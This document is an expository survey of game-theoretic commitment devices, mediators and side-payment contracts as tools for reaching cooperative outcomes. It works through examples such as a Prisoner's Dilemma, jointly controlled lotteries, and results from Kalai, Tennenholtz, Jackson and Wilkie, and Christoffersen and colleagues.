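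If both players submit the same plan, the rule *R* adds their numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ modulo 1, keeping only the fractional part of the sum. The players then take the actions the plan assigns to that result. If the plans differ, or either is blank, each player takes their own fall-back action.

In the game with fighting options, one plan gives each player 5. If the result is between 0 and 0.5, the trend setter fights and the copier relinquishes. If it is between 0.5 and 1, they do the reverse. For example, if the trend setter submits 0.7 and the copier 0.6, the sum is 1.3. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.3, so the trend setter gets the prize.

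Neither player can bias the draw alone. If the copier's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so is the result, whatever number the trend setter adds, just as turning a fair wheel by a fixed amount after it has been spun leaves every position equally likely. Game theorists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*. In Tennenholtz's program game, the players rely on the computer to make a fair draw. Here each player only needs their own number to be random, although *R* must still add the numbers correctly and impose the result.

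In equilibrium, both players submit the same plan, draw their numbers uniformly from 0 to 1, and draw their fall-back actions from their minmax strategies. A player who submits a different plan, or none, triggers the opponent's fall-back action and can expect at most the minmax payoff. The plan is individually rational, so it gives each player at least that much. In the game with fighting options, a player who deviates gets 2 instead of 5. In the example game, the plan for mutual cooperation puts all the probability on one cell, so the random numbers don't affect the outcome, and both players name defection as their fall-back action.

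The space is voluntary because both players take their fall-back actions whenever either one submits a blank plan. A player who submits a blank plan therefore acts unconditionally, and the opponent's fall-back action is the same whatever that player does.

The fall-back action must also stay hidden from the opponent's device. A device in this model chooses a definite action, so a player who wants to punish at random must make the random choice beforehand, when writing the device. If the copier has written "style A" and the trend setter's device could read this, it would choose style B and get 3, more than the minmax payoff of 2. Kalai and colleagues exclude devices that can react to a planned punishment in this way. They say they do this for simplicity, and that other proofs could use more natural device spaces, for example by having a device punish any opponent that reacts to its planned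 punishment.

A full folk theorem generally requires infinitely many devices. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a game with rational payoffs, a finite voluntary space can produce every feasible, individually rational payoff only if those payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The region in the example game is not a rectangle. This matters little in practice, because the four devices in the lawyers example already support (2, 2), and a finite space can reproduce every individually rational plan whose probabilities are multiples of, say, one hundredth.

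### Keeping the numbers secret

The lottery is fair only if neither player sees the other's number first. If the copier knew that the trend setter had submitted 0.7, the copier could submit 0.9, bring the result to 0.6 and take the prize. Manuel Blum posed this problem in *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981) with a divorced couple who live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. In his example, Bob does not want to call heads and then hear Alice toss a coin and announce that he has lost.

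Kalai and colleagues propose sealed envelopes for a similar dispute over custody of a child. The parent who gets custody receives 3 and the other 2, but both get 0 if they don't settle. The parents sign a contract, and each submits an envelope containing a 1 or a 2. If the numbers match, one parent gets custody; if not, the other does. A parent who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability expects 2.5, whatever the other picks.

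Cryptography can replace the envelopes. Each parent openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Under standard assumptions, nobody else can work out in practice how many prime factors the number has, but the parent can easily prove it later by revealing them. The contract compares the numbers of factors instead of the numbers in the envelopes.

Real sources of randomness may also be biased. If a player's coin lands heads 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this can always submit heads and make the coins match 60% of the time. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) solves this by combining many tosses. Each pair of tosses is scored so that the expected score is zero whatever one side does, and the total after many pairs determines the result. One side can then shift the odds only by an arbitrarily small amount,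 even if it chooses all its own tosses. The scoring requires knowing each coin's odds in advance.

### Why program games reach less

Tennenholtz's folk theorem gives the players at most 3⅛ each in the game with fighting options, if both are to get the same, against 5 each from commitment devices. His players randomise independently. Suppose each relinquishes with probability *p* and otherwise fights in a style chosen by a fair coin. When both fight, each averages 2, and a player who fights alone gets 10. Each therefore expects

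2(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) = 2 + 6*p* − 8*p*².

Independent players do best at *p* = ⅜, where each gets 3⅛ on average. This is less than the 5 that coordinated players get, because independent players both fight with probability 25/64 and both relinquish with probability 9/64. The 2007 draft makes the same comparison for a game in which each player gets only 1 when both fight. Independent players then get 2 7/9 each, and coordinated players again get 5.

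The gap is surprising at first, because Tennenholtz's programs can make random choices while they run and these devices cannot. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to a difference in which equilibria each model considers. Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which each player submits one definite program. In the device game, players may choose their devices at random, and the rule *R* can combine the two random choices into one.

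The limit therefore comes from Tennenholtz's analysis rather than from programs themselves. Two players could each write a random number into their programs, if the language let a program read the other's number and ignore it when comparing the rest of the text. Kalai and colleagues see advantages both in randomising inside the program and in randomising before choosing a device. The first makes it easier to punish at random, while the second works with devices that cannot randomise.

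### Devices that recognise only each other

The proof requires both players to submit exactly the same plan. If one proposes giving the trend setter the prize 50% of the time and the other proposes 51%, the rule treats this as complete disagreement, and each ends up with about 2. The 2007 draft acknowledges that players need substantial coordination to do better than minmax play. It suggests a default plan, such as the one with the highest total payoff, that players could accept by submitting only a random number. In the published article, Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where the sale goes ahead only if both sign the same one. They think ordinary conversation would usually be enough for this kind of coordination.

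Conversation helps less when the devices are built by people who have never met. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, point out that the devices in this kind of folk theorem avoid circularity by recognising particular devices, so they fail to cooperate with other devices that would make the same decisions. Suppose another town trained "fair" lawyers who cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. A fair lawyer and a flexible lawyer would both defect, although they are equally willing to cooperate. The exact-match program has the same weakness. The general definition permits broader devices, such as a flexible lawyer who also accepts fair ones, but whoever writes the response function has to know about the other type.

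### Who builds the devices?

Kalai and colleagues set out to find what is mathematically possible, and they say that their devices may not be "natural" in real life. They leave open whether an outside body builds the devices or the players produce them on their own.

If an outside body builds the space of commitment devices, the subject becomes part of *implementation theory*, which studies how a designer can write the rules of a game to bring about certain outcomes. The builder of the space in the proof would need to know only the players' available actions, not their payoffs. But that space also permits wasteful and lopsided outcomes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a smaller space, allowing only efficient or fair outcomes, might be better. To build one, the designer would generally have to know the payoffs.

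If the players create the devices, Kalai and colleagues expect the question to lead to the evolution of language, because players need a vocabulary to express commitments. One of their examples uses devices as a language. A treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at home. They cannot talk, and they move at the same time. Without devices, they can find the treasure at most two times in three.

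Each player now has two devices to choose from. The "stubborn" device stays at its owner's home. The "flexible" device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise. They always meet at the treasure, because each player's choice of device reveals what they know, and where the flexible device goes depends on the other player's choice.

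Both answers require the players to accept the same rule *R* and let their devices recognise each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing commitment strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible implementations. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) raises a related problem using the coin-matching game, where one side's program can exploit another that conditions on it in a simple way. It concludes that the players seem to need some commitment to the form of the game itself. Kalai and colleagues assume such a commitment when they fix *R* in advance, because *R* determines which devices exist and what each can see.

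## What can a mediator achieve if players may refuse it?

Commitment devices have to recognise each other, so the people who build them must agree on a format. A mediator makes this unnecessary, because one party plays for everyone who asks it to. Monderer and Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009), which builds on their 2006 conference paper.

The mediator in Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* cannot change the base game, collect fines, take away an action or control players who refuse it. The paper keeps to these limits because, although a mediator that saw every action and could impose fines of any size could bring about any outcome, very few real situations have one.

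### A third option in the example game

Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, considers a mediator that cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for one who delegates alone. In the example game, each player then has three choices:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 | −1, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
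| Player 1 delegates | 4, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If player 2 cooperates or defects, player 1 does as well by delegating as by defecting, and better than by cooperating. If player 2 delegates, player 1 gets 2 by delegating, 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Delegating is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning that whatever player 2 does, it is at least as good for player 1 as any other choice, and sometimes better.

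This table is the same as the one for the divorcing spouses without the tough lawyer, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. But if both players are defecting, either can switch to delegating without losing anything, and the other then gains 2 by delegating too.

### One party with several moves

A mediator's rule specifies, for every group of players who might delegate, the actions the mediator will take for them, or a lottery over combinations of actions. The players are in a *mediated equilibrium* if everyone delegates and nobody would gain by refusing alone.

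A mediator can achieve more than Tennenholtz's programs because it can choose both players' moves with a single lottery, while the programs randomise separately. In the game with fighting options, a mediator can toss a coin to decide which player relinquishes, giving each an expected payoff of 5. If only one player delegates, the mediator fights for that player in a randomly chosen style, so the other can expect at most 2. The players must trust the mediator's coin, but they don't need the jointly controlled lottery of Kalai and colleagues. The player chosen to relinquish can't fight instead, as they could after a recommendation, because they have delegated the move to the mediator.

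A mediator that controls several players' moves can also punish defectors more easily. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates could not reliably punish a defector because the other two had to decide separately whether to hire a lawyer. A mediator could cooperate on behalf of all three, and hire lawyers for the other two if one refused. The pirate who refused would then get 9 instead of 10.

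*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, measures how much this power helps when people choose which machine will do their work. In a version of its first example, ten people each have one job. Machine L always costs its user 1.1. Machine R costs each user 1 if all ten use it and nothing otherwise. R is the better choice whatever the others do, so without a mediator everyone uses it, for a total cost of 10. A mediator can instead pick one person at random to use L, which lowers each person's expected cost to 0.11. If anyone refuses, the mediator sends all the others to R, and the person who refused faces a cost of at least 1.

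Sharing the sacrifice by lottery works because the ten jobs are alike. Davis and colleagues show that a mediator can do less when jobs differ. In their worst case for two jobs, the sizes are 1 and about 2.41. The delay on the fast machine equals the total size of its jobs, and the delay on the slow machine is about 3.83 times that total. If both jobs go to the fast machine, each waits 3.41. The total delay, weighted by job size, would be lowest if the small job went to the slow machine, where it would wait 3.83. But its owner would refuse, because the job never waits longer than 3.41 on the fast machine. The mediator could persuade the owner by sometimes sending the large job to the slow machine, but that would cancel out the saving. The lowest weighted total the mediator can achieve is therefore about 21% above the lowest possible. Paying the owner of the small job would solve the problem,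 but the mediator can only choose machines for the jobs and cannot make payments.

### Groups that refuse together

In a mediated equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but two or more players may still gain by refusing the mediator together. In 1959 Robert Aumann defined a *strong equilibrium* as one in which no group can change its actions so that every member gains. Mutual defection in the example game is not a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by cooperating. It is a strong equilibrium for both players to delegate, because no cell of the table gives both more than 2. Monderer and Tennenholtz call a strong equilibrium of a game with a mediator a *strong mediated equilibrium*.

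They prove that such equilibria exist in many symmetric games, where the players' positions are interchangeable. A symmetric game only needs to be "balanced", which roughly means that the players could divide the total payoff so that no group could secure more on its own. In balanced symmetric games, the equilibrium also yields the highest possible total payoff.

Their other main result concerns groups of up to *k* players. If *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*) divides *n*, every symmetric game with *n* players has an equilibrium that withstands all such groups and yields the highest total. Every symmetric game therefore has one that withstands single players. There is also always one that withstands pairs if the number of players is even, and one that withstands groups of up to three if it is a multiple of six. If *k*! does not divide *n*, such an equilibrium may or may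 not exist. Tennenholtz notes that the Israeli parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so any symmetric game its members played would have an equilibrium that withstands groups of up to five.

Voting shows why large groups are hard to deter from refusing a mediator. In an example from Peleg and Procaccia's *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, five people choose among four options and the one with the most votes wins. Two favour *a*. The other three favour *b*, *c* and *d* respectively, and all rank *a* last. If everybody votes honestly, *a* wins with two votes. A mediator can deter any one voter from refusing, since it can cast the other four votes for whatever that voter likes least. But the three who rank *a* last can refuse together and vote for *b*, which they all prefer to *a*. The mediator cannot change that result with the two votes it has left.

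### What the mediator can see

The mediator in the example game needs to know only who has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* studies mediators that may know more, named after computer network routers, which have access to the messages passing through them. A fully informed routing mediator also sees the actions of players who did not delegate, and can base its clients' actions on them. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz call this mediator's rule a conditional contract, though it involves no payments.

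Peleg and Procaccia distinguish "simple" and "informed" mediators by how they can punish players who refuse. A simple mediator can base its punishment only on who refused, so the punishment has to work whatever those players do. An informed mediator can choose a different punishment for each action they might take, so it can deter more.

The extra information also leaves a player who refuses the mediator worse off. In the coin-matching game, suppose player 2 delegates and player 1 doesn't. A simple mediator can do no better than toss a coin for player 2, so player 1 wins half the time. An informed mediator sees player 1's coin before choosing, so player 2 wins every time. Player 1 can still choose freely, but not privately as with a simple mediator.

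An informed mediator must also act last. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz say that, in a sense, players can then use the base game only through the mediator, which receives every player's action but cannot alter it. Even a player who refuses the service must therefore rely on the mediator to pass their move on unchanged.

In return, informed mediators can produce good outcomes in many more games. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz consider "minimally fair" games, in which everyone has the same actions and players who choose the same action get the same payoff, as when jobs of different sizes share machines. They show that an informed mediator can always bring about the outcome that is best for whoever does worst, and that no group gains by refusing together. For Davis and colleagues' two jobs, this outcome puts both on the fast machine, which is fair but not the lowest-cost arrangement.

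Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz also consider a stronger condition, an equilibrium in *group dominant strategies*, in which no group can make all its members better off by deviating, whatever the players outside it do. The mediator in the example game meets this condition, but they argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma is essentially the only game in which a mediator that knows only who delegated can do so. Even informed mediators generally cannot meet it in zero-sum games or job scheduling.

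### Punishing at the clients' expense

A mediator can punish a player who refuses it only through the moves of the players who accepted, and they may suffer as well. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a platform that books restaurant tables. If one customer chooses a restaurant without using the platform's advice, the platform punishes that customer by sending everyone else to the same restaurant, where most of them can't get a table either.

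If all players are sure that the others will delegate, the mediator never has to carry out its threat to punish those who refuse. But players who are still learning sometimes refuse, and carrying out the threat then hurts the players who did delegate.

McAleer and colleagues propose a *Pareto mediator*, which never punishes. Each player submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it. If at least two players agree, the mediator calculates everyone's payoffs from the submitted actions. It then looks for actions that give the players who agreed the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off.

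In the example game, both players should submit "defect" and allow changes. These actions would give each player 0, so the mediator replaces them with mutual cooperation, which gives each 2. If player 2 does not allow changes, player 1's "defect" stands and protects player 1. If player 1 instead submits "cooperate" and player 2 submits "defect", player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 4. The mediator leaves these actions in place because it cannot help player 1 without hurting player 2. A player's submitted action therefore works like the fall-back action in Kalai and colleagues' proof.

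In any two-player game, delegating to the Pareto mediator is weakly dominant. With three or more players this no longer holds, and refusing may be weakly dominant. A mediator that never punishes also cannot achieve some outcomes. In the game with fighting options, when both players fight, no change can help one without hurting the other, so the Pareto mediator changes nothing and the players average 2 each. With the mediator that threatens to fight, they get 5 each.

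McAleer and colleagues compared the punishing mediator with the Pareto mediator in simulations with simple learning programs. The two did equally well in random games with two players and two actions. The punishing mediator did progressively worse as they added players or actions, and very few learners delegated to it in games with many actions. They also tested the restaurant example with data from the review site Yelp, giving the mediator only estimates of what each customer liked. When the estimates were poor, the learners protected themselves by refusing to delegate, and the results were the same as they would have been without a mediator.

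### A mediator that learns its rule

In these models, someone writes the mediator's rule before play. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) instead trained a mediator by trial and error alongside the players. Each player learned to increase its own reward, and the mediator learned to increase the total reward of those who delegated to it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, players without a mediator almost always defected. With one, they delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate only when both players delegated.

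The same method failed in a larger public-good game. Each of three players has one unit to keep or contribute, and all three share double the total contribution equally. If everyone contributes, each player gains 1 compared with nobody contributing. A mediator that maximises its clients' total payoff contributes for them as soon as two players delegate. Each client then gains 1/3, but the third player stays out because that brings a gain of 4/3, compared with 1 from joining.

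Ivanov and colleagues worked out how the mediator could remove this temptation. When only two players delegate, it should contribute for them with probability ¾. Staying out is then worth 1 to the third player, the same as joining, and the two who delegated expect ¼ each. If the mediator instead never contributed unless everyone delegated, it would deter the third player more strongly, but the other two would get nothing if the third refused by mistake.

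Two conditions were added to the mediator's training so that it would learn such rules. Players who delegate must do at least as well as they would by declining, and players who decline must do no better than they would by delegating. On a scale where 1 means that everyone contributes, groups of three players scored 0.65 with the original mediator and 0.89 with the constrained one. With ten players, the scores were 0.005 and 0.83.

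The experiments also varied how long a player's consent lasted. In a repeated game with three players, the constrained mediator scored 0.48 when players could withdraw at every step, and 0.99 when each decision bound them for ten steps. With the longer period, delegating has to benefit a player only on average over the ten steps, not at each one. The mediator achieved more because the players gave up some of their freedom to refuse. The experiments did not test whether groups could gain by refusing together, since the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of players.

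### Why should the players trust it?

Every result so far assumes that the mediator follows its rule, but a mediator may have interests of its own, and someone may pay it to break the rule. Suppose both players in the example game delegate, and player 2 secretly asks the mediator to defect for player 2 while still cooperating for player 1. Player 2 would get 4 instead of 2, and so would pay up to 2 for this. Player 1 would get −1. If player 1 believes there is a probability *p* that player 2 has bribed the mediator, player 1's expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p* from delegating and 0 from defecting without the mediator. Player 1 therefore stops delegating once *p* exceeds ⅔.

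*Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2008) examines this problem for mediators who collect private information and announce a result. In one kind of auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who offers $1,000 and learns that the price is $999 cannot tell whether anyone bid $999, and an auctioneer who earns a percentage of the price has a reason to invent that bid. A bidder who suspects this will bid less than the item is worth to them, so the item may go to someone who values it less but trusts the auctioneer more.

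If the auctioneer opens all the bids in public, everyone can check the result, but everyone's bid becomes known. Izmalkov and colleagues prove that the players can have both privacy and a result they can check if the mediator handles sealed envelopes in public and uses a device to shuffle them, as in a fair lottery. They reject using a computer instead, because a manufacturer can easily build one that does something other than what it declares, and the players would have to agree on whose computer to use.

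If a mediator acts publicly, players can notice cheating, but in a game played once they may notice only after the mediator has acted. Someone else would then have to punish the mediator. An honest mediator may also be bad at its job. Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues compared the worst stable outcome under a mediator that only recommends actions with the worst Nash equilibrium. They found that in larger games there was no limit to how much worse the outcome with the mediator could be.

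The mediator must also be able to make the players' moves, and the players must be unable to take them back. Tennenholtz mentions brokers, who can trade for their clients, and routers, which can send their users' traffic. In the example game, the mediator would need to hold each client's unit of the public good. Otherwise, delegating would be only a promise to hand it over. Members of parliament cannot give their votes to a mediator, so Tennenholtz suggests that they could instead commit to following its instructions. They would still cast their own votes, so something would have to enforce the commitment.

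If the same players meet repeatedly, later rounds can provide some of that discipline. In *Mediated subgame perfect equilibrium*, Ewerhart and Zeng (2026) study infinitely repeated games in which everyone sees past actions and a mediator communicates privately with the players. The private messages and the mediator's internal records become public at the end of each round. Ewerhart and Zeng define a version of the minmax payoff for this setting, which a standard optimisation method can calculate, and use it to determine which payoffs the players can sustain. For two sufficiently patient players, the conditions for sustaining a payoff are the usual ones for repeated games, but in general the conditions allow more outcomes than usual.

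## What do contract models assume about signatures, payments and courts?

Davis and colleagues' mediator could not persuade the owner of the small job because it had no money to offer. In a contract model, players can pay each other. They still choose their own moves, so every action of the base game remains available, and the contract changes only the payoffs. A player who owes 3 for defecting alone can still do so, but no longer gains by it.

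Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people with clear property rights and costless bargaining would reach an efficient outcome through contracts. If money is worth the same to everyone, that is the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the example game, it is mutual cooperation, which has a total payoff of 4, compared with 3 if one player cooperates and 0 if neither does. Jackson and Wilkie devised this game to show that players may miss the efficient outcome even when contracts are costless and always bind. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, proved that contracting players always reach it. The two models differ mainly in who proposes a contract and who has to sign it.

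### Offers that need no signature

Jackson and Wilkie's players act in two stages. They first announce, at the same time, what they will pay each other for each combination of actions. Then they choose their actions, knowing all the announcements. If the players choose the pair of actions *x*, player 1 gets

*v*₁(*x*) + *t*₂₁(*x*) − *t*₁₂(*x*),

where *v*₁ is the payoff in the base game, *t*₂₁ is what player 2 has promised player 1, and *t*₁₂ is what player 1 has promised player 2. The promised amounts cannot be negative, so a player can offer money but not demand it. An offer binds the player who makes it, and nobody has to accept it.

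In the example game, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and costs the other 3. Each should therefore be willing to pay the other 2 for cooperating. If both make this offer, the payoffs become:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now weakly dominant for both players. Their payments cancel out, so each ends up with 2. Jackson and Wilkie credit this insight to Guttman (1978), and it seems to confirm Coase's argument.

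But the players also choose their offers, and player 1 has a better one. Suppose player 2 still offers 2 for player 1's cooperation. Player 1 instead offers slightly more than 1, say 1 + ε, for every unit of the public good that *either* player contributes:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2 − 2ε, 2 + 2ε | −ε, 3 + ε |
| Player 1 defects | 3 − ε, ε | 0, 0 |

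Player 1 now does better by defecting, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can see this and cooperates, because ε is better than nothing. Player 1 gets almost 3 instead of 2.

Player 1's promise to pay for player 1's own contribution counteracts player 2's offer. If player 1 paid only for player 2's contribution, there would be a second equilibrium, in which player 1 contributes alone and gets 1. The extra promise removes that equilibrium by making contributing unattractive to player 1.

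Jackson and Wilkie note that a court may refuse to enforce such a promise because the other side does nothing in return, which lawyers call a lack of consideration. They add that a player can get almost the same effect by making the payment vary slightly with the other player's action.

### The solo payoff

Jackson and Wilkie turn this example into a general test. A player's *solo payoff* is the most that player could be sure of, or get arbitrarily close to, if nobody else could make offers. If the player's offers lead to a game with several equilibria, the solo payoff is based on the worst one for that player. In the example game, player 1 would offer 1 + ε for player 2's cooperation and then defect. Player 2 would cooperate, and player 1 would get 4 − (1 + ε) = 3 − ε. Player 1's solo payoff is therefore 3, and so is player 2's.

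A player can secure the solo payoff even when the other player also makes offers. If player 1 expects player 2 to promise certain payments, player 1 can cancel them by promising the same payments back, then add the solo offer. When offers are definite, each player correctly expects the other's offers in equilibrium, so each must get at least their solo payoff. In the example game each player would need at least 3, or 6 in all, but the highest total is 4. This rules out mutual cooperation and every other combination of definite offers and actions. Jackson and Wilkie report that the only equilibria have players choosing their offers at random.

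Three theorems cover two-player games. All use *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, which requires the players' plans to remain an equilibrium from every point the game might reach, so that nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out. The first theorem concerns equilibria that exist without payments. If neither player randomizes in such an equilibrium, it survives the introduction of offers exactly when it gives each player at least the solo payoff. The second theorem extends this requirement to every outcome, including those that depend on payments.

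For outcomes that depend on payments, that requirement is necessary but not sufficient, because the payments can create new temptations. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's games, player 1 has to promise player 2 a payment of 3 for a certain deviation, since otherwise player 1 would make it. But player 2 then gets 7, including the penalty, if player 1 deviates and 6 if not, so player 2 would gain by paying player 1 a small amount to deviate. To account for this, each player's solo payoff in the third theorem is calculated with the other player's minimum necessary promises already in place. An outcome is possible exactly when it gives both players at least that much.

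The result depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The solo payoffs are again 3 each, but mutual cooperation now gives each player exactly 3, so the players can reach it.

Offers can also eliminate an efficient equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie give an example with three equilibria, worth (2, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3), where every other outcome is worth nothing to either player. The first equilibrium has the highest total, but each player can use offers to steer the game towards the one worth 3 to them. In a simpler coordination game, with one equilibrium worth 2 to each player and another worth 1 to each, offers eliminate the worse one instead.

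Coase's reasoning holds when only one side affects the other. If a steel mill's smoke dirties a laundry's washing but the laundry does nothing to the mill, the laundry can pay the mill to produce the efficient amount. Between competing firms, the outcome depends on how they compete. Two firms that compete on price can each promise to hand over half the monopoly profit if they undercut the other, and both then charge the monopoly price. Two firms that choose quantities cannot collude this way, to their customers' benefit, because each could secure at least 80% of the monopoly profit alone.

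### A third player or an escrow account

Jackson and Wilkie's conclusion is much more favourable with three or more players. Every equilibrium of the base game survives, and players can also reach any combination of pure strategies that gives each of them at least as much as some equilibrium of that game.

The number of players matters because a promise is harder to cancel with three players than with two. Suppose player 1 wants to rule out a certain action and promises to pay each other player a large sum *M* if player 1 takes it. With two players, player 2 can cancel this by promising *M* back. With three, player 2 would have to promise 2*M* to cancel both payments but would receive only *M*, so the commitment holds.

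The third player can be someone who takes no action in the base game and has no stake in its result. Adding such a person to the example game makes mutual cooperation, with payoffs of 2, 2 and 0, an equilibrium outcome. Jackson and Wilkie compare this person to an escrow account, where players leave deposits that they get back only if they behave as agreed.

This works only if nobody strikes a separate deal with the holder of the money. Jackson and Wilkie point out that the other players could together undo one player's promises. If groups can deviate, the results look more like those for two players. Schelling's house buyer faced the same danger when the seller offered the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

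### Payments that the other side must accept

Jackson and Wilkie's players can refuse a payment only indirectly, by promising it back. In Yamada's *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (2003), players can refuse outright. Each player announces their offers and which payments they will accept, and a payment is made only if the recipient has agreed to it.

This alone does not make mutual cooperation an equilibrium outcome in the example game. Suppose it did. At least one player, say player 1, would then get no more than 2. Since defecting alone yields 4, player 1 must have promised player 2 at least 2 in that event, and player 2 must have agreed to accept it. Player 1 can then refuse all payments from player 2 and lower the promised payment to 1.5. If player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, player 1 now gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 0.5. Player 1 wants to defect whatever player 2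 does, and player 2 cooperates because 0.5 is better than nothing. Player 1 therefore gains by changing the promises, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium outcome.

Yamada's remedy is to let each player's acceptance depend on the other's offer. Each player promises to pay 2 if they defect alone, and accepts the other's payments only if the other has made exactly the same promise. If player 1 tries the cheaper offer, player 2 refuses it. Player 1 then gets 0 if both defect, or 1 by cooperating alone and collecting player 2's penalty of 2. Both are less than the 2 player 1 gets from mutual cooperation.

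Yamada proves that, for two players, this method can support any outcome with the highest total payoff, as long as each player gets at least as much as in some equilibrium of the base game where nobody randomizes. For larger groups, Yamada's proof also makes the payments depend on whether everyone has accepted. Nobody needs to pay more than they earn in the base game if the outcome gives no player a negative payoff. In the example game, the defector pays the 2 out of a payoff of 4.

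Acceptance in this model works much like a commitment device, since it responds to what the other player has committed to. It also has the weakness of Tennenholtz's matching program, because a player who accepts only one exact offer turns down all the others, including equally good ones.

### One proposer and a unanimous vote

Christoffersen and colleagues designed their model for AI agents that learn by trial and error, each pursuing its own reward. One agent proposes a contract, and the others accept or decline. If anyone declines, the agents play the base game without a contract. If all accept, the contract moves reward between them according to what they do, and it may also include a payment on signing.

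Suppose player 1 proposes that a player who defects alone must pay the other 2.5. The payoffs become:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Player 1 defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2, the gain from cheating, has this effect. Both players would sign, because each expects 2 with the contract and 0 without it.

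But player 1 can also charge player 2 a signing fee of 2, because player 2 gets 0 by declining. Player 2 then ends up with 2 − 2 = 0 and player 1 with 2 + 2 = 4.

Player 2 accepts a fee of 2, even though the contract then brings no gain, because equilibrium requires player 1 to have a best choice. If player 2 declined a fee of exactly 2 but accepted anything lower, player 1 could always do better by raising the fee closer to 2, from 1.9 to 1.99 to 1.999, and would never find a best fee.

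Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem applies this argument to games with any number of players and many steps, in which everyone can see the state of the game. If the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible total payoff. The proposer can get at most that total minus what the others would get by declining, since anything more would leave someone worse off than if they had declined. A contract that combines a fine with signing payments reaches this limit. The fine is as large as anything a player could earn in the whole game, so it deters every departure from the best joint plan, and the payments leave everyone else with only what they would get by declining. Because the proposer collects the whole gain from cooperation, they want it to be as large as possible.

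A contract can therefore be efficient but unfair. Christoffersen and colleagues consider the lopsided division harmless for a fleet of robots that must spread out over several locations, but clearly unfair in other settings. They suggest limiting the size of the payments, though this might reduce the total.

The theorem also assumes that player 2 can make a payment of 2 when signing, before cooperation has produced anything, so a player without savings or credit could not sign.

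### What a court has to see

Agents can't break the contracts in Christoffersen and colleagues' model, because the contracts change the agents' rewards directly. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that reputation, deposits or courts might enforce their players' promises, but they don't model any of these. In both cases, whoever transfers the money needs to know what the players did. Jackson and Wilkie assume that any third party, such as a court, can observe the players' actions.

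Watson (2024), in *Contractual Chains*, makes the same assumption and states its limits more precisely. The enforcer recognises every action but does not know which game the players are playing. It can therefore carry out the payments a contract specifies but cannot impose payments of its own to improve the result.

Christoffersen and colleagues show that the enforcer can sometimes do without a record of players' actions. Deviations from the agreed plan must be *detectable*, meaning that the state of the game after each step reveals whether a player has departed from the plan and, if so, which one. Formally, the states that can follow when everybody complies must not overlap with those that can follow a deviation by any one player, and the states that can follow deviations by different players must not overlap with each other. The contract can then base its payments on successive states.

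The example game shows why the enforcer needs to know who defected. Suppose a court can count the units of the public good but cannot tell who contributed them. To deter both players from defecting, a contract would have to make each of them at least 2 worse off when the count falls from two units to one. But the players can only pay each other, so whatever one loses the other gains. No contract based on the count can therefore make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

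With three or more players, a court's partial view can also cause inefficiency in a less obvious way. Watson proves that in some of these games, contracts based on what the court can see would support the efficient actions, but the players never agree to those contracts in equilibrium, whatever procedure they use to negotiate.

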